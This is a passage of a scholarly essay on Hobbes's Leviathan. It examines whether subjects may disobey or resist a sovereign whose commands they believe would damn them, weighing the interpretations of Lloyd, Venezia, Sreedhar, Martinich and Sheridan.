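Lloyd built an interpretation of *Leviathan* around the problem of commands that subjects believe will damn them in a 1992 book, and Murphy devoted an article to it, *Hobbes on Conscientious Disobedience* (1995). Lloyd uses the term "transcendent interests" for whatever a person will die to secure, such as salvation, justice or the safety of his children. In *Decriminalising Hobbes*, an interview with Marshall, she says that no sovereign has "a big enough stick" to make people obey if they think obedience means losing eternal life. She adds that Hobbes grants this and does not call them irrational.

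If so, Hobbes cannot have thought, as is commonly supposed, that force and fear are enough to create order. Lloyd quotes him on what would compel people who do not know their duty: "An army you will say. But what shall force the army?" Since threats cannot change beliefs either, she thinks the only remedy is to argue with believers from a source they already trust, and then to teach their children better doctrine. This would explain why Hobbes devoted so much of *Leviathan* to the Bible, which he would not have needed to discuss if he had relied on the threat of punishment.

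Venezia, in *Lloyd's Orthodoxy*, notes that Lloyd connects transcendent interests with continuity, an assumption in the formal theory of choice. Suppose the subject faces three possible outcomes: he lives and God saves him, he hangs and God saves him, or God damns him. Continuity requires that he would accept some risk of damnation, perhaps a tiny one, to escape hanging. If his interest in salvation is transcendent, he will not accept any. His choices are consistent, but there is no rate at which he would trade salvation for earthly goods, so no increase in the penalty will make him obey.

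Lloyd is right about what Hobbes says in chapters 38 and 43, but Hobbes did not think that most people behave this way. In chapter 14 he says that although invisible spirits have more power than men, the fear of men "is commonly the greater fear". The church papists are evidence for this, since a fine of a shilling a week brought many of them to services they thought heretical. Threats work on most believers, but the minority they fail to move is important if it includes the people whom others follow.

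A sovereign can also use penalties that work without frightening anyone. Exile would remove the shoemaker from the parish whether or not he feared it, although Hobbes says in chapter 28 that exile is scarcely a punishment if a man keeps his property, because "the mere change of air" does him no harm and often does the commonwealth no good.

Venezia has a different objection to Lloyd's account, on which a subject obeys because his reasons, taken together, favour obeying. He thinks this keeps the structure of the older view, since a man who obeys for the sake of heaven and one who obeys for fear of hanging are both weighing reasons. He starts instead from chapter 25, where Hobbes distinguishes commands from counsel. Someone giving counsel points to the hearer's benefit, while someone giving a command says "do this" and expects no reason beyond his own will. Venezia follows the legal philosopher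 Joseph Raz in concluding that a sovereign's command excludes some of the subject's other reasons and takes their place. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge, for example, does not add the order to his reasons for and against holding it.

A sovereign's command can displace a subject's own reasons about taxes, but not his reason for avoiding damnation. A man who thinks a tax foolish should still pay it, and would miss the point of having a government if he reopened the question every year. But Hobbes calls it madness to obey a command that will damn the subject, and he could hardly do so if the command had already displaced the subject's reason for avoiding damnation.

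On Lloyd's reading, someone who has studied chapter 43 carefully and remains unconvinced has been given no sufficient reason to obey, yet Hobbes plainly thinks he must. The chapter partly supports both Lloyd and Venezia. Hobbes opens by weighing eternal death against natural death, as Lloyd would expect, but near the end he tells the private man that the judgment is not his to make, which is closer to Venezia's reading. Hobbes probably noticed no conflict because he expected the weighing always to favor obeying the king.

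### False doctrine, denial and the mistaken believer

Suppose a Christian king orders his subjects to affirm that purgatory exists, and it does not. On Hobbes's view, a subject who refuses acts unjustly. Hobbes treats such errors as hay and stubble on a sound foundation, the belief that Jesus is the Christ. Anyone who holds that belief also holds "implicitly" everything that follows from it, even if he lacks the skill to work it out, so reciting a false conclusion does not make him lose the foundation.

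If an infidel king forbids Christians to profess their faith, a layman can obey by keeping quiet, without denying his faith. By the rule in chapter 43, speaking out would be unjust even if a minister ordered it, since Hobbes argues in chapter 42 that no minister of Christ can oblige anyone against the sovereign's command. If the king also orders Christians to deny Christ aloud, Naaman's licence allows them to obey. Strictly, the layman may not refuse, although Hobbes tells him to expect a reward in heaven if he does.

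The distinction between command and counsel makes that last combination a little less strange. Hobbes's example of counsel in chapter 25 is Christ's advice to the rich man to sell all he has, because Christ gives the man's own benefit, "treasure in Heaven", as the reason. Such counsel, which for Hobbes includes the saying about those who kill the body, can come with a promise of reward without creating a duty. But it cannot release a man from a covenant, so the injustice to the king remains even if God overlooks it.

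Hobbes holds that a pastor must refuse an infidel king's order to deny Christ because obeying would desert the charge he has undertaken, not because he should fear damnation. The pastor is the only person in these examples whom Hobbes requires to refuse.

The Baptist weaver's case is harder. Suppose he sincerely but wrongly believes that attending the parish church will damn him. If the rule in chapter 43 applies only when the danger is real, his refusal is unjust, because he could safely obey. Yet given his belief, it would be madness to go. In the *Elements*, Hobbes excused people who refused to do what they believed would damn them, even if they were wrong. He does not repeat this in *Leviathan*, and he says in chapter 25 that ignorance of the law is no good excuse where every man has a duty to know it. Since Hobbes makes the king the interpreter of both God's law and the king's own, it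 would be strange if a mistake about God's law excused a subject more readily than a mistake about the king's.

But God will probably not hold the refusal against him. Hobbes says in chapter 43 that whoever "unfeignedly desireth to fulfil the commandments of God" has all the obedience that salvation requires, because God accepts the will for the deed. The weaver stays at home because he has that desire, and he believes that Jesus is the Christ. So he wrongs the king, who may punish him, but he still goes to heaven.

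Hobbes's position is harder to defend if the weaver gives in and attends. In chapter 29 Hobbes says that he does not sin, since the law is his public conscience. But in chapter 43 he says that God accepts the will for the work "as well in good as in evil men". A weaver who goes to church convinced that God forbids it has willed to disobey God, whatever the church is really like. If God judges by the will, that looks worse than staying at home. Hobbes could reply that the weaver also wills to obey his sovereign, which God has commanded. But if the weaver had thought that God wanted him to obey this particular order, he would not have been afraid of it. Persons had argued in much the same way from Romans 14 against the church papists. Hobbes rules this argument out in chapter 29, but his own account of obedience allows it again.

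It is unclear what the king gains by punishing such a man. According to chapter 28, the law of nature requires punishment to aim only at some future good, and Hobbes thinks punishment should form men's wills to observe the law. If the weaver fears hell more than any penalty, hanging him will not form his will. It may form the wills of his neighbours, especially those who would pretend to have scruples to get a free Sunday. The argument for leniency therefore works only if the king can tell who is sincere, and Hobbes insists throughout that he cannot.

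Hobbes says that when a law fines people for taking God's name in vain, the fine punishes the offence and is not "the price of a dispensation to swear". He would presumably say the same of the fine for missing church. A recusant who paid his twelve pence every week would then be as much in the wrong as before, even if he thought the payment had settled the matter.

### Eternal death and the right to defend oneself

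Chapter 21, where Hobbes sets out the liberties of subjects, does not mention salvation. Nearly all the liberties it lists protect the body. Jolley reads the chapter as arguing that even an absolute state leaves subjects all the freedom they have reason to care about. He thinks Hobbes took the same view of religion: no ruler can control inward belief, so subjects have all the religious freedom they need for salvation, which also requires obedience. That may well be why the chapter leaves salvation out. But this argument would not reassure a subject who thinks his salvation also depends on how he worships.

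In chapter 21, Hobbes lets a man disobey an order to abstain from food, air, medicine, "or any other thing without which he cannot live". His account of hell makes this list easier to extend than he may have intended. On that account, the damned rise with bodies and then die a second time, so damnation is a delayed bodily death. A Catholic who believed that he would die for ever if he gave up the Mass could therefore claim that he could not live without it.

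Sreedhar (2010) has gone furthest in widening the right to disobey. She argues that it covers important cases in which nothing directly threatens the subject's life. In *Hobbes on Resistance*, a critical review of her book, Martinich sets out the three principles behind her argument: a covenant is valid only if each party can reasonably expect the others to perform it; nobody can transfer a right if doing so would defeat the covenant's purpose; and people transfer only the rights that purpose requires.

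It is doubtful how far these principles help someone who fears damnation. The principle about reasonable expectations helps him most, since nobody can sensibly expect a man to do what he thinks will damn him. The principle about purpose is less clear. Hobbes says in chapter 21 that people set up a sovereign for peace among themselves and defence against a common enemy, and salvation is not one of these purposes. But if a man who believes in eternal life is trying to preserve himself, it would be very odd for him to give it up in return for thirty years of safety. Hobbes and the later Locke disagree about whether he must give up control of his worship for the sake of peace, and Sreedhar's third principle cannot settle the question.

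Martinich thinks that Sreedhar extends the right much too far. In his view, subjects keep only the right to defend themselves against immediate danger. They have given up the right to govern themselves, which they would need to plan against more distant threats. Hobbes places damnation after the end of the world, so it is about as remote as a threat can be. But people hand over their defence against distant dangers because the sovereign can deal with those dangers, for example by catching robbers before they reach the house. He can do nothing about the last judgment, so a subject who gives up his defence against it gets no protection in exchange.

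The text still gives Martinich some support. In chapter 27, Hobbes excuses a man who breaks the law from terror of present death. He imagines the man reasoning that he will die now if he refuses and later if he complies, so complying gains him time. A Christian who reasoned this way would obey a command he believed would damn him, because damnation comes later than execution. Hobbes's excuse covers only people who give in to threats, not those who resist them.

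A different part of chapter 21 of *Leviathan* gives a subject who refuses a stronger case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Lloyd and Sreedhar point out that Hobbes seems to give subjects broad rights of refusal where their families or their honour are at stake. In *De Cive*, for example, a son may refuse to execute his father, because he would rather die than live in infamy and the king can easily find someone else to do it. Under *Leviathan*'s general test for dangerous or dishonourable tasks, a subject may refuse unless refusal "frustrates the end for which the sovereignty was ordained".

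If a man may prefer death to disgrace, it is hard to see why he may not prefer death to damnation. One weaver who stays home from church on a Sunday does not frustrate the peace of England, but ten thousand, encouraged by preachers, might. Hobbes similarly lets a timid man send a substitute to war, but not when the country needs everyone who can carry a weapon. On this test, the weaver's liberty to refuse would depend partly on how many other people wanted it. That is a sensible rule for a government, but an awkward one to give a man who fears for his soul. Unlike the soldier, the weaver cannot send a substitute, because the law requires him to attend in person.

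Hobbes would have resisted this use of the test, because someone has to decide whether a refusal endangers the peace. Sheridan reports that the philosopher Howard Warrender thought each subject must judge for himself when his obligation ends. She replies that Hobbes trusts private judgment only within very narrow limits, such as when a man sees the executioner coming for him. In her view, the right of self-defence is therefore not a right of conscientious objection, and by itself it has no political force, because it puts no duty on the sovereign and casts no doubt on his laws.

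She is persuasive about Hobbes's intentions. Anyone can recognise a gallows, but the evidence that kneeling leads to hell is a disputed text, which Hobbes authorises the king to interpret. But Hobbes held that people may defend themselves because they cannot bind themselves not to, rather than because they judge danger well. A man terrified of hell may judge that danger badly and still be unable to promise to do what he believes will send him there. Hobbes's reason for the right of self-defence therefore extends to the weaver, even though the political order he wanted the right to fit into does not allow that extension.

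### Resisting the punishment

The weaver may resist the men who come to hang him, whether or not his refusal was just. Sheridan thinks such resistance is justified only if a man accepts the law and the state's reasons for punishing him but is unable to go quietly. She relies on chapter 14, where Hobbes says that armed guards lead criminals to execution even though the criminals have consented to the law that condemns them. A recusant who denies that the law could bind him at all would not meet Sheridan's condition.

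Chapter 21 does not support her. There Hobbes extends the right even to people who have unjustly resisted the sovereign or committed a capital crime together, and who all expect to die for it, saying they may "join together, and assist, and defend one another". Their original offence was unjust, but taking up arms afterwards to save their lives is "no new unjust act". Such people accept very little about the government that is trying to kill them. If a king makes holding a Baptist meeting a capital crime and a whole congregation is caught holding one, its members may, on Hobbes's wording, barricade the door.

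People who refused an order because they feared damnation might still worry about Romans 13, where Paul says that whoever resists the higher power resists the ordinance of God. Schrock (1991), in *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan*, observes that Hobbes does not mention the passage anywhere near his declarations of the right to resist. The omission matters for them because Hobbes says in chapter 43 that subjects who resist even an infidel sovereign sin against the laws of God. He presumably meant rebellion and not a prisoner's struggle for his life, but a congregation resisting from behind a barricade falls somewhere between the two.

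Hobbes does give the king a way to end the siege. An offer of pardon takes away the plea of self-defence, and anyone who fights on after it acts unlawfully. This is reasonable for ordinary rebels, since they can go home. But if the king will pardon only those who come to church next Sunday, the Baptists cannot accept without doing what they barricaded the door to avoid. They still see themselves as defending themselves against death, since they expect eternal death if they accept the pardon and bodily death if they refuse it.
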